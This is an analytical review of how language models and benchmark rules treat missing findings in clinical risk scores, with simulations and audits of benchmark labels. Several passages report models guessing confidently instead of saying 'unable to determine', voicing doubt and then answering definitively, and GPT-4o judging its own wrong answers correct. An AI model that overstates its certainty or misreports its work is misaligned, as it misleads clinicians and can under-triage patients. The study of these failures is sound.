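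An underestimated risk can also lead to more treatment. Doctors who consider an anticoagulant for someone with atrial fibrillation may use CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke and HAS-BLED to estimate the risk of bleeding. An earlier stroke adds points to both scores. If the record doesn't mention one and the model assumes there was none, it may underestimate both risks. A lower stroke risk weakens the case for the drug while a lower bleeding risk strengthens it, so the combined effect on treatment could go either way.

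### Inputs with no normal value

The derivation assumes that each missing item has a normal value, but some don't. One of Vera Zúñiga's six calculators, the Cockcroft-Gault formula, estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors use it to adjust the doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

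The formula multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. It gives a measurement instead of a sum of points, but thresholds at 30 and 60 mL/min divide its results into categories in the same way.

A 70-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, and his weight is missing from the record. His clearance is about 0.75 times his weight in kilograms, so it reaches 60 if he weighs a little over 80 kg. A model that assumed 75 kg, the average in Vera Zúñiga's simulated population, would get a clearance of 56 and place him in the middle category. If he actually weighs 90 kg, his clearance is 67, and he might get a lower dose than he needs. A model that assumed 85 kg would get 64, but his clearance would be only 52 if he weighs 70 kg, and he might get too much of the drug.

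An assumed average weight can therefore be too high or too low, so the error doesn't consistently make the result more reassuring. Assuming a normal creatinine level, however, makes failing kidneys seem healthy, as in the other scores, because creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The effect of an assumption depends on which input is missing, even within one formula.

The Bishop score, one of the 16 scores in ClinDet-Bench, raises a similar problem. Doctors use it to judge whether a pregnant woman's cervix is ready for labour to be induced. A closed cervix is normal for most of pregnancy and an open one is normal during labour, so there is no single normal value to assume.

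### Abstaining when the answer is certain

In the second wrong answer that Watanabe and colleagues publish in full, GPT-5.2 abstained on the newborn whose Apgar total had to be between 7 and 9, which is normal whatever the muscle tone. The model correctly found that it could not determine the exact total, but then wrongly concluded that it could not confirm whether the total was normal.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made opposite errors, but each left out a short check. Gemini 3 Pro worked out which missing results would change the verdict, then dismissed the possibility. GPT-5.2 never worked out whether the missing item could change the verdict. It could have found out by giving muscle tone 0 points, the worst possible value, which would have left the total at 7.

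Assuming normal muscle tone gives this baby a total of 9 and the correct verdict, "met". A model that habitually assumes normal values would get this baby right but could get the one with the heart rate of 90 wrong, and nothing in its working would distinguish the two cases. A model that habitually abstains would be wrong about this baby but right about the one with the heart rate of 90.

GPT-5.2's abstention would matter little in a delivery room, because a midwife can check muscle tone in seconds. It would matter more when someone reviews the record later. Staff usually score a newborn at one and five minutes after birth, and if nobody recorded the muscle tone then, no later examination can recover it.

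## How many patients are misclassified when missing is read as normal?

Vera Zúñiga applied a fixed rule to 1,200 simulated emergency patients, treating every missing value as normal. The rule put about 9% of them in the wrong risk category, and nearly all of these errors were under-triage, meaning the assigned risk was too low. The rule comes from MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation in which some official answers depend on assumed values.

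### The convention in MedCalc-Bench

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 test cases for 55 popular medical calculators. Nineteen of the calculators are rules such as HEART and CURB-65, and 36 are formulas such as Cockcroft-Gault. Each case has a patient note, a question such as "What is the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score?" and one correct answer, called the label. Most of the notes come from a public collection made up largely of case reports from medical journals.

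GPT-4 extracted the inputs from these notes, and one person with a medical background checked them, according to the published version of the paper. A script for each calculator then computed the label. If a note doesn't mention a yes-or-no finding and the finding can't be inferred from it, the script treats the finding as absent.

Vera Zúñiga describes the convention more broadly, as treating any unmentioned input as absent or normal, but that doesn't seem to fit numerical inputs. Khandekar and colleagues kept a note from the public collection only if it contained every number the calculator needs and at least half of all the inputs. A pneumonia note that doesn't mention confusion could therefore be in the test, but only if it includes a urea result.

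In the paper's example of such a note, a man of 70 has signs of pneumonia, a blood pressure of 87/55, a respiratory rate of 18 and a urea level well above the CURB-65 cut-off. GPT-4 marked confusion as "Not Mentioned". The man gets 1 point each for age, blood pressure and urea, so his total is 3 or 4, depending on whether he was confused, and his pneumonia is severe either way. But MedCalc-Bench requires the exact total. Under the convention the label would be 3, and a model that answered "3 or 4" would get no credit.

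GPT-4 made the same assumption in one of its wrong answers in the paper. For PERC, it counted coughing up blood, oestrogen use and earlier clots as absent because the note had "no mention" of them. The only error noted in the comment beside the answer is the one about clots, because the patient did have an earlier clot.

### What audits of the labels found

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and the ability to run code, recompute each label without seeing the original. Enough copies agreed to give a new label in 887 of the 1,047 cases. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66, together 27% of the test set.

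Physicians then recomputed 50 of the most contested cases. Their answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The researchers chose these cases for their disagreement, so the 80% that didn't match the original label overstates how often the original labels are wrong overall. The comparison was also lenient, since it counted most whole-number scores as agreeing if they differed by no more than 1 point, even though a single point can change the risk category.

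The 66 "unknown" labels are the most relevant to missing findings, though some have other causes. In one case, the question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The number of "unknown" labels may also be too low. They make up 7.4% of the new labels, whereas Vera Zúñiga found that 41 of 100 test notes for five calculators left even the risk category open. An exact total is harder to determine than a category. Part of the gap arises because most of the 55 calculators are formulas and their notes contain all the numbers. But the instructions also let the Gemini copies infer missing information where this seemed reasonable, so they may themselves have often assumed that an unmentioned finding was absent.

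Ye and colleagues recommend keeping the unanswerable cases, changing their labels to "N/A" and telling models that abstaining can be correct. Developers use these labels to train models as well as test them. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them on the 50 cases that the physicians had answered. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4% accuracy, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels reached 51.9%. The two sets of labels differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from assumed findings.

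The scripts contain errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score for chronic illness, a misspelled variable name gave every patient with liver disease 0 points for it, as if the documented disease were absent. Other errors affected the HEART score and the urea threshold in CURB-65. Vera Zúñiga used both scores, but the errors probably made little difference to that study's results, because Vera Zúñiga's own code reproduced the label for every HEART and CURB-65 note in the main sample. That check started from the benchmark's inputs, so it could not reveal a misread note.

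### A simulation with known answers

When a real record omits a finding, a researcher usually can't tell whether the patient had it. Vera Zúñiga avoided this problem by creating the patients first and then their records. There were 200 patients for each of six calculators: HEART, CURB-65, PERC, Cockcroft-Gault, the Wells score for a clot in the lung, and qSOFA, a three-item score for suspected sepsis.

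A program drew each patient's findings using plausible frequencies for an emergency department and left each finding out of the record with a probability of 30%. It redrew cases until half were undeterminable. Claude Sonnet 5 then turned the remaining facts into a note, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared the note with those facts.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes and marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Under the rule, the code treated unknown inputs as normal. The table compares the results with those from a second version of the program, which calculates the range of possible scores and asks a simulated clinician about any missing finding that could change the category. The "noisy" clinician can't answer 10% of the questions and gets 5% wrong.

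| Measure | Missing = normal, ideal clinician | Asks when needed, ideal clinician | Missing = normal, noisy clinician | Asks when needed, noisy clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 91.2% | 99.4% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Answered before the category was determined | 40.0% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Under-triage | 8.5% | 0.1% | 8.4% | 0.3% |

Of all cases, 50% were undeterminable, and the rule answered too early in 40%. It still asked roughly one question for every five patients, presumably about inputs such as age and weight that have no normal value.

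The 8.5% under-triage rate is a share of all 1,200 patients, including those who belonged in the lowest category and so could not be under-triaged. By the study's counts, 535 patients belonged in a higher category, and the rule under-triaged about 102 of them, or 19%.

Reading errors explain little of the misclassification. When the program received the documented facts directly, accuracy under the rule was 91.8% and under-triage was 8.2%. Some simulated patients were implausible because the program drew their findings independently, but removing the 12 clearest examples barely changed the results.

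The exact percentages depend on choices made by the preprint's single author, who set the frequencies of the findings and reviewed how each calculator was to work. The notes are also tidier than real ones, and the model that wrote them belongs to the same family as the model that read them. In a small comparison with notes by a Qwen model, this shared family seemed to give the reading model an advantage of about 3 percentage points. The gap between the rule and the program that asks is more reliable than either accuracy figure, since both worked from the same notes.

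### Why accuracy hides the problem

The rule gave an answer too early for about 480 patients and placed about 106 in the wrong category. Even if every error came from an early answer, about 78% of the early answers would still be correct.

They were correct because most of the missing findings happened to be normal. In the simulated PERC patients, for instance, only 3% had coughed up blood, so assuming that a patient hadn't was right 97% of the time. Accuracy counts these lucky answers as correct, and the 91.2% also includes the roughly 600 patients whose notes were enough to determine the category.

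With the noisy clinician, the rule was slightly more accurate than the program that asks, at 88.0% compared with 87.0%. That program abstains if the clinician can't answer the one question that matters, and the study counts an abstention as an error. The rule seldom asks, so it seldom has to abstain. Despite its higher accuracy, the rule is more dangerous. When an abstention is counted as the highest category still possible, the rule's under-triage rate is 8.4%, compared with 0.3% for the program that asks.

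How many patients the rule misclassifies also depends on how much the records leave out. Vera Zúñiga created new groups of patients at three levels of missingness and weighted the results to match the share of undeterminable cases that arises naturally at each level, instead of fixing that share at half. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that all errors occurred in undeterminable cases.

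| Chance that a finding is missing | Undeterminable cases | Accuracy of missing = normal | Errors per 100 undeterminable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.2% | 96.4% | 14 |
| 30% | 61.0% | 89.9% | 17 |
| 50% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 21 |

When more findings are missing, more cases are undeterminable, and each of those cases is more likely to be misclassified because the rule that missing means normal has to be right about several findings at once. At 30% missingness, 61% of cases are naturally undeterminable. The main experiment fixed that share at 50%, so it slightly understated how many patients would be misclassified.

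The program omitted findings at random, which doctors don't do. If doctors are more likely to record an abnormal finding than a normal one, the rule would make fewer errors on real notes with the same amount of missing information.

### Published case reports

Vera Zúñiga also tested the rule on 584 published case reports, covering five of the six calculators, from the training set of MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected release of the benchmark. The documented facts determined the risk category in 52% of the reports (95% confidence interval 48% to 56%).

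| Calculator | Case reports | Category determined | Category matches the label when missing = normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | 124 | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 125 | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | 85 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | 125 | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | 125 | 13% | 22% |
| All | 584 | 52% | 69% |

PERC does well because a single failed criterion is enough to make the result positive, and most of these patients probably failed at least one. HEART needs far more information. Vera Zúñiga's version has 11 inputs, and its two thresholds make it less tolerant of uncertainty about the total score.

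The 52% depends on how accurately the model extracted findings from the reports. Marking a documented finding as unknown makes a report seem less complete than it is, which can lower the share. The share was 47% with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that overlooked more of the documented negatives in the simulated notes. The choice of reports may have raised the figure. If the training reports passed the same filter as the test notes, they contain every number the calculator needs, and ordinary notes would determine the category less often.

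Vera Zúñiga concludes from the last column that the rule "gave the right category for only two-thirds of real case reports". That is a doubtful reading, because the 69% measures agreement with the benchmark's labels and three other things affect it:

- The labels rest partly on the same assumption. If a report doesn't mention a recent operation, both the rule and the label may count it as absent, and they agree whether or not the patient had one. This probably explains much of the Wells result, where only 19% of reports determined the category but 81% matched the label.
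- For Cockcroft-Gault, the benchmark uses actual, ideal or adjusted weight depending on the patient's body-mass index. Vera Zúñiga's code doesn't, and it reproduced only 51% of the labels even from the benchmark's own inputs. Many of the mismatches therefore have nothing to do with missing findings.
- For HEART, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the benchmark on only 73% of the inputs. When Qwen3.5-9B read the same reports, the share of matching categories fell from 22% to 9%, although the rule was the same.

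The shared assumption makes the rule look better than it is, and the other two problems make it look worse. Without HEART and Cockcroft-Gault, the figure would be about 86%. In a smaller sample of 100 test notes, it was 84% with all five calculators. The simulation is better evidence of how often the rule is wrong, because its true findings are known.

### The rule and the models

The simulation measures what happens when a program always assumes missing values are normal. Language models make that assumption only some of the time, as the ClinDet-Bench results showed, so the 8.5% does not estimate how many patients a model would under-triage.

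The models in Vera Zúñiga's study rarely treated missing findings as absent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to mark each input as present, absent or unknown, wrongly marked an unmentioned input as absent about 26 times in 1,200 notes. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent that could query the ideal clinician, answered too early in 0.2% of cases. But Opus had a list of the calculator's inputs and could request any of them, whereas the models in ClinDet-Bench had to recall the inputs and could not request more information.

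## Why would a model assume that an unreported finding is normal?

Misreading the record is probably not the main cause, since the models in Vera Zúñiga's study rarely mistook an unmentioned finding for an absent one. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Watanabe and colleagues' data on clinical scores are directly relevant to only one of them, the gap between knowing a rule and using it.

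### Normal findings are the likelier text

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that models "may be biased toward plausible completions" because they learned to predict likely text. Most patients have not coughed up blood, so a text that mentions the symptom will usually report that it is absent. When a model writes out its working and reaches an item the record omits, "absent: 0 points" is often the most probable way to continue. The model then adds up the points, which it does well.

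The researchers cite their error analysis as evidence, since the most common mistake was treating an unmentioned finding as absent. But the other explanations predict the same mistake. The researchers did not test their idea directly by varying how probable a missing finding was.

The explanation also simplifies what models learn, because text prediction teaches a model the probability of every possible continuation, not only the most likely one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. If 3% of similar patients had coughed up blood, a calibrated model would fill in "present" about 3% of the time, and it would do so much more often for a common finding. Hypertension is common in older people with atrial fibrillation, so text prediction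 alone should sometimes lead a model to assume that a patient has it. Watanabe and colleagues do not report how often the assumed values were abnormal.

### Silence in a medical note can mean normal

Doctors and nurses leave many normal findings out of their notes. Some hospitals use charting by exception, in which nurses record only departures from a defined norm. Doctors usually record that a finding is absent only if its absence bears on the diagnosis. A note about a sprained ankle will not mention that the patient has never coughed up blood. A model trained on many such notes could learn to treat an unreported finding as probably normal, and it would often be right.

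The same habits are a weaker reason to assume an unreported finding is normal when that finding is an input to a relevant score. A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung should ask about coughing up blood and record the answer either way, so if the note doesn't mention it, perhaps nobody asked.

This explanation is a conjecture. No one appears to have measured how often an unreported finding is meant to be read as normal in the text that models learn from, or tested whether models have learned this convention. At least one group of test designers has adopted it, since the scripts behind MedCalc-Bench count unmentioned findings as absent.

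A model can read an unreported finding as normal in ClinDet-Bench because the plain and step-by-step prompts do not explain how to interpret missing findings. The undeterminable CHADS2 case gives only a man's age, palpitations, diagnosis, blood pressure and pulse. A doctor who received this from a colleague might assume the man had never had a stroke, because the colleague would have mentioned it. The few-shot prompt removes the ambiguity, since its worked cases score each unmentioned condition as "0 or 1".

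Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the man with pancreatitis is evidence against this explanation, at least in that case. The model listed the four blood tests as missing, so it had not assumed the results were normal, yet it still answered "not met".

### Tests reward an answer

Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them. If a question about pneumonia omits the urea result, a student can reasonably guess that urea is normal or doesn't matter. A model trained on many such questions could learn to make the same guess about a real record, even though nobody has checked that the record contains the necessary facts.

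The way tests are scored adds to this. Many give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. They argue that optimising models for such scores produces models that guess.

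One proposal is to tell the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above 0 only when p is greater than t.

Vera Zúñiga's simulation shows how much this would matter for missing findings. When treating missing findings as normal led to a premature answer, that answer was still right about 78% of the time. The table gives the average score for those answers, compared with 0 for abstaining.

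| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.20 |

Under ordinary grading, assuming normal values is clearly the better strategy. If t is 0.9, it is much worse than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues support their argument with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the guessing changed. ClinDet-Bench offers "unable to determine" as an answer and gives credit for it when it is correct, so if rewards explain the premature verdicts there, the models must have learned to guess during training.

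### What happens to abstention during training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this explanation in *AbstentionBench*. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they deleted everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It was right for 88% of a sample that people had also labelled.

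The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The developers started with a model trained only to predict text. They trained it first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the answers people prefer, and finally to earn rewards for answers that a program can check.

The first two training stages improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. But on questions with missing context, which are most like an incomplete patient record, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few questions of this kind. The final stage, which used checkable rewards, also reduced abstention.

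These results are the best evidence that later training can teach a model to answer incomplete questions. They do not show which part of the training was responsible, because the stages differ in both method and data.

Training for reasoning had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning training had targeted. When one of them, s1.1, was given more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. It often expressed doubt in its written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded definite answers too strongly, but they did not test this.

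In Watanabe and colleagues' later pair test, GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes when it reasoned more. This seems to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' result, but they tested whether models abstain, which the pair test did not measure. GPT-5.5 is also newer than any model in AbstentionBench. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1, the newest closed model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this.

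### Knowing a rule without using it

A model may correctly explain how a score works and still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified that line as not rhyming.

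The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed in 40% of their attempts to produce an example and the same share of their attempts to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, which is an error score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

In ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues found that accuracy was 0.79 on scores that a model had explained correctly and 0.77 on scores that it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). They suggest that explaining a score and reasoning with it "may be largely independent abilities".

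That conclusion is too strong for the data, for several reasons:

- The figures combine three prompts and all three kinds of case, including the complete cases that models nearly always get right. They do not show whether models give more premature verdicts on scores they explain badly.
- The 0.77 comes from only 15 combinations of a model and a score, and five of them involve Llama 4 Maverick.
- GPT-4o did much worse on the one score it explained incorrectly, with an accuracy of 0.50 compared with 0.78 on the others.
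- An explanation with one wrong cut-off may count as incorrect but still lead to the right verdict for most patients.

The comparison and the models' accuracy of about 98% on complete cases both make it less likely that the main problem is failure to recall the scoring rules. That accuracy also distinguishes these models from the ones in Mancoridis and colleagues' study, because models in ClinDet-Bench could both state the scoring rule and use it. They often failed to check whether the missing findings could change the verdict, and the explanation task did not ask about that check. A closer parallel would be to ask a model when a missing finding makes a verdict impossible, and then give it incomplete records.

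### Is the check "fundamentally difficult"?

In their preprint, Watanabe and colleagues call the reasoning behind this check "fundamentally difficult for current LLMs". The final version adds "to perform autonomously" to that phrase and includes a new experiment. With the few-shot prompt, every model answered at least 88% of the undeterminable cases correctly.

If models can do the check after seeing the procedure and a few worked cases, they can handle the arithmetic and the logic. They still have difficulty starting the check without being told to. Gemini 3 Pro came close in the pancreatitis case. It worked out unprompted that three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal, but then gave a verdict as though that could not happen.

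Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in mathematics. They tested five small open models on unsolvable problems, such as one that used an operation without defining it. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. The weakest model abstained correctly on 17% of the problems and the best on 54%.

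The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Most probes could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. The activations therefore contained information about whether a problem was solvable, even when the model answered it anyway. But a probe can't show that a model uses this information, and it may only detect doubts that the model has already written down.

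Liu and colleagues also built a method that monitors a model's reasoning for such signals and steers the model towards abstaining. It raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 62% to 61%. For these models and problems, much of the failure was in not acting on information the models already had.

Some results fit Watanabe and colleagues' stronger claim better. GPT-4o, for example, reviewed its own step-by-step answers to 60 undeterminable cases and judged all of them correct, although only 39 were. The review prompt asked whether each answer was right but did not mention missing information. A general request to check an answer may not make a model consider what the record omits.

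Premature verdicts were also more common on longer scores, possibly because the check gets harder as the number of items grows. A tendency to write likely text could also produce this pattern. If the verdict would change only when several missing findings were all abnormal, as in the pancreatitis case, the milder verdict is more probable, and a model with that tendency would be more likely to assume it.

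### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An experiment could use a case in which the missing finding is probably abnormal. The 72-year-old woman with pneumonia had a CURB-65 total of 2 or 3, depending on her urea. If the note added that she had advanced kidney disease, which usually raises urea, a model that fills in the likeliest value should put her at 3, while a model that treats unreported findings as normal should still put her at 2. A model that answers "unable to determine" in both versions has avoided the error.

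Another experiment would add "urea not measured" to records that don't mention urea. If models give premature verdicts because they treat an unreported finding as normal, most of these verdicts should disappear. If models are filling in likely values or have learned always to answer, the change should have less effect. The added words might also prompt a model to check for gaps, so a control version should mention an unmeasured test that the score doesn't use.

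To test the effect of rewards, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same incomplete medical questions, give only one copy credit for abstaining correctly, and then test both on clinical scores that neither had seen in training. Running ClinDet-Bench on the Tülu 3 versions would take less work and would show at which training stage premature verdicts increase, but not why.

The few-shot prompt combines a procedure, worked cases and a lesson by example that unmentioned findings are unknown. Researchers could also test each part separately, and test adding only the sentence "Could the missing findings change the verdict?" If that sentence restored most of the accuracy, models would already be able to do the check and only need a reminder. If telling them that unmentioned findings are unknown worked just as well, many of the errors would come from how they read the note. If they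 needed the full procedure, Watanabe and colleagues would have a stronger case that models cannot plan the check for themselves.

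## Is it ever right to assume a normal value?

In intensive care, doctors and researchers routinely count unmeasured values as normal, and the rules of at least one widely used score require this. *APACHE II* (1985) introduced a score from 0 to 71 that rises with the risk of dying in hospital. The score combines 12 routine measurements with the patient's age and previous health. According to *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* (Rashan, Püttmann and colleagues, 2025), the Dutch intensive-care registry scores missing APACHE II values as normal and cites the original publication for this rule.

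Another score, SOFA, grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 and adds up the grades. According to the review *The SOFA score*, its developers replaced a single missing value with an average of the values just before it. Later researchers averaged the values on either side or carried the last one forward. None of these methods works for a new patient with no earlier values. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised the score using data on 3.3 million patients. They mainly assumed that missing values were normal, so an organ system with no measurement got 0 points.

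Some researchers avoid assuming that missing values are normal. *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II* covers 1,034 acutely ill patients. Like SOFA, SAPS II is an intensive-care score. Of the patients, 17.4% lacked at least one SAPS II input and 23.4% lacked at least one SOFA input. The researchers used multiple imputation, which estimates several plausible values for each gap from the recorded data and combines the results.

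### Why a missing test can be good news

The best argument for assuming normal values is that doctors choose which tests to order. A doctor who sees no sign of liver trouble may not measure bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. The missing result is then evidence that the liver is healthy. This is an example of informative missingness, in which the absence of a measurement provides information about the patient.

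Ranzani and colleagues' data fit this argument. Of about 1,003,000 patients with a total SOFA-2 score, 9.5% died in intensive care. Only about 116,500 of these patients had complete data, and 19.3% of them died. By subtraction, about 8.2% of the patients with at least one missing value died, less than half the rate among those with complete data.

The median total was 3 with normal-value imputation and 7 among patients with complete data. The patients with complete data were much sicker, so the difference doesn't measure the bias from assuming normal values.

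Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026), using 29,820 admissions to four Swedish intensive-care units. On the first day, 27.7% had no liver score and 14.2% had no blood-clotting score. The researchers counted these missing scores as normal and carried the last value forward on later days. When a patient who died within 30 days was paired with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher first-day total about 81% of the time. With multiple imputation instead, the total distinguished the two groups less well.

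This result shows that an assumed normal value can be useful, but not that it is true, since nobody knows what the missing bilirubin levels were. The 0 may have improved the predictions because it also marked patients whose doctors had seen no need for the test. The assumption probably also did little harm, since the liver and clotting scores were the weakest predictors of death, though the assumed zeros may partly explain why they were weak.

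### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether a normal value is likely depends on why the measurement is missing. Statisticians distinguish two main cases, which Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi apply to language models in *Mind the data gap* (2025, later retitled *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*). A value is missing at random if the chance that it is missing depends only on findings in the record. It is missing not at random if that chance also depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded.

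Suppose an emergency department measures urea more often in older patients with pneumonia and considers nothing else. Urea is then missing at random, because the record gives every patient's age. Among 72-year-olds, patients without a urea result have the same spread of urea levels as patients with one. Bayes' rule shows why. If M means that the value is missing, then:

p(value | record, M) = p(value | record) × p(M | record, value) ÷ p(M | record)

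When a value is missing at random, the last two terms are equal and cancel out, so learning that the value is missing doesn't change how probable each possible value is. The best estimate comes from similar patients who had the test. If many 72-year-olds with pneumonia have raised urea, that estimate may be abnormal, so we can't assume a value is normal just because it is missing at random.

Suppose a doctor looks at a patient's eyes, sees no yellowing, doesn't write this down and doesn't order a bilirubin test. The bilirubin value is missing not at random, because the doctor decided not to test based on a sign of the bilirubin level that isn't in the record. Untested patients will tend to have lower levels than tested patients whose records are otherwise the same, so a normal value is more likely for them than the tested patients' results suggest.

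A value that is missing not at random can also be more likely to be abnormal. If a man with chest pain is so ill that the team takes him to have a coronary artery opened before drawing blood, his unmeasured troponin is probably high.

Multiple imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random. If doctors mainly test the patients they worry about, this method will tend to make untested patients look sicker than they are, which may be why it did worse in the Swedish units. Normal-value imputation instead assumes that patients without a result are healthier than their records alone would suggest.

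### Where the assumption fails

A clinic that can't perform a test will lack the result for its sick patients as well as its healthy ones. Heilbroner, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *LIFE*, also list irregular follow-up and errors in recording or combining data as reasons for missing laboratory results. They warn that these gaps can bias statistics and weaken clinical models, particularly for groups with poor access to care.

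Rashan and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the Dutch registry with a network of registries in Asia and Africa. The Dutch registry treats missing APACHE II values as normal, while the network estimates them by multiple imputation because a missing value there may reflect a lack of resources.

The choice can also affect how a hospital compares with others. Registries divide a unit's deaths by the number the score predicts, and a ratio above 1 may indicate poor care. Suppose 20 of a unit's 100 patients die, as expected for patients that ill, so the ratio should be 1. If the unit lacks several tests and the registry assumes normal results, the score may predict only 16 deaths. The ratio then rises to 1.25, and the unit's care appears worse than it is.

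Some conventions call for assuming a normal value when the patient's condition explains why a finding is missing. Doctors can't properly assess the consciousness of a heavily sedated patient, so *Assessing SOFA score trajectories in sepsis using machine learning* used the last coma score from before sedation, or 15 out of 15 if that score was unknown. A score of 15 means fully alert and gives 0 points for the brain. In Helleberg and colleagues' data, the brain score was the strongest predictor of death among the six organ systems, so a mistaken 0 for the brain could matter more than a mistaken 0 for the liver.

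Researchers can test a way of filling gaps by hiding known results and trying to predict them, as Heilbroner and colleagues did with records from a database of about 1.1 million cancer patients. But known results come from patients a doctor chose to test, and untested patients may differ from them. The study also found that every method tested gave predictions that were too close to the middle of the range, so even elaborate imputation can make an abnormal result look ordinary.

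Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, wanted to calculate an index of bodily wear and tear from ten measurements, but 413 values were missing for 100 patients. Reviewers searched the patients' charts for diagnoses that suggested an unhealthy value, such as diabetes when the HbA1c result was missing. They found such a diagnosis for 49 of the missing values (12%).

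A normal value would probably have been wrong for most of those 49. It may also have been wrong for some of the other 364, since a patient can have an abnormal value without a related diagnosis. The 12% is only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately included many patients who had been to hospital and some of the search terms were broad. "Infection", for example, counted as evidence of a high C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

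### Can a language model tell what a gap means?

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether language models can use the information in missing measurements. They selected 500 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They gave the models data from each patient's first 48 hours in a coronary care unit and asked them to estimate the probability that the patient would die there. They used four sizes of Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and two Google models, Gemma and MedGemma, which has additional medical training.

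The study scored the estimates by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what happened. An estimate of 50% for every patient gives a log-loss of 0.693. Information about which measurements were missing improved the estimates of a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, lowering its log-loss from 0.579 to 0.518.

The researchers compared four prompts. The first left out the missing measurements, and the second listed them as "Not measured". The third added an instruction to work out why values were missing, and the fourth added a statement that a missing value meant the doctor considered the patient stable. The table shows the average log-loss.

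| Model | Gaps left out | Gaps marked | Asked to explain gaps | Told that gaps mean "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

Marking the gaps improved the estimates for some patients and worsened them for others, so average accuracy hardly changed. Asking the models to explain the gaps made the four largest models less accurate. The larger Qwen models tended to raise their estimates of the risk of death, although the researchers think a missing test is usually a sign that the patient is stable. Only the prompt that stated what a gap meant, which the larger models had not inferred on their own, improved all six models.

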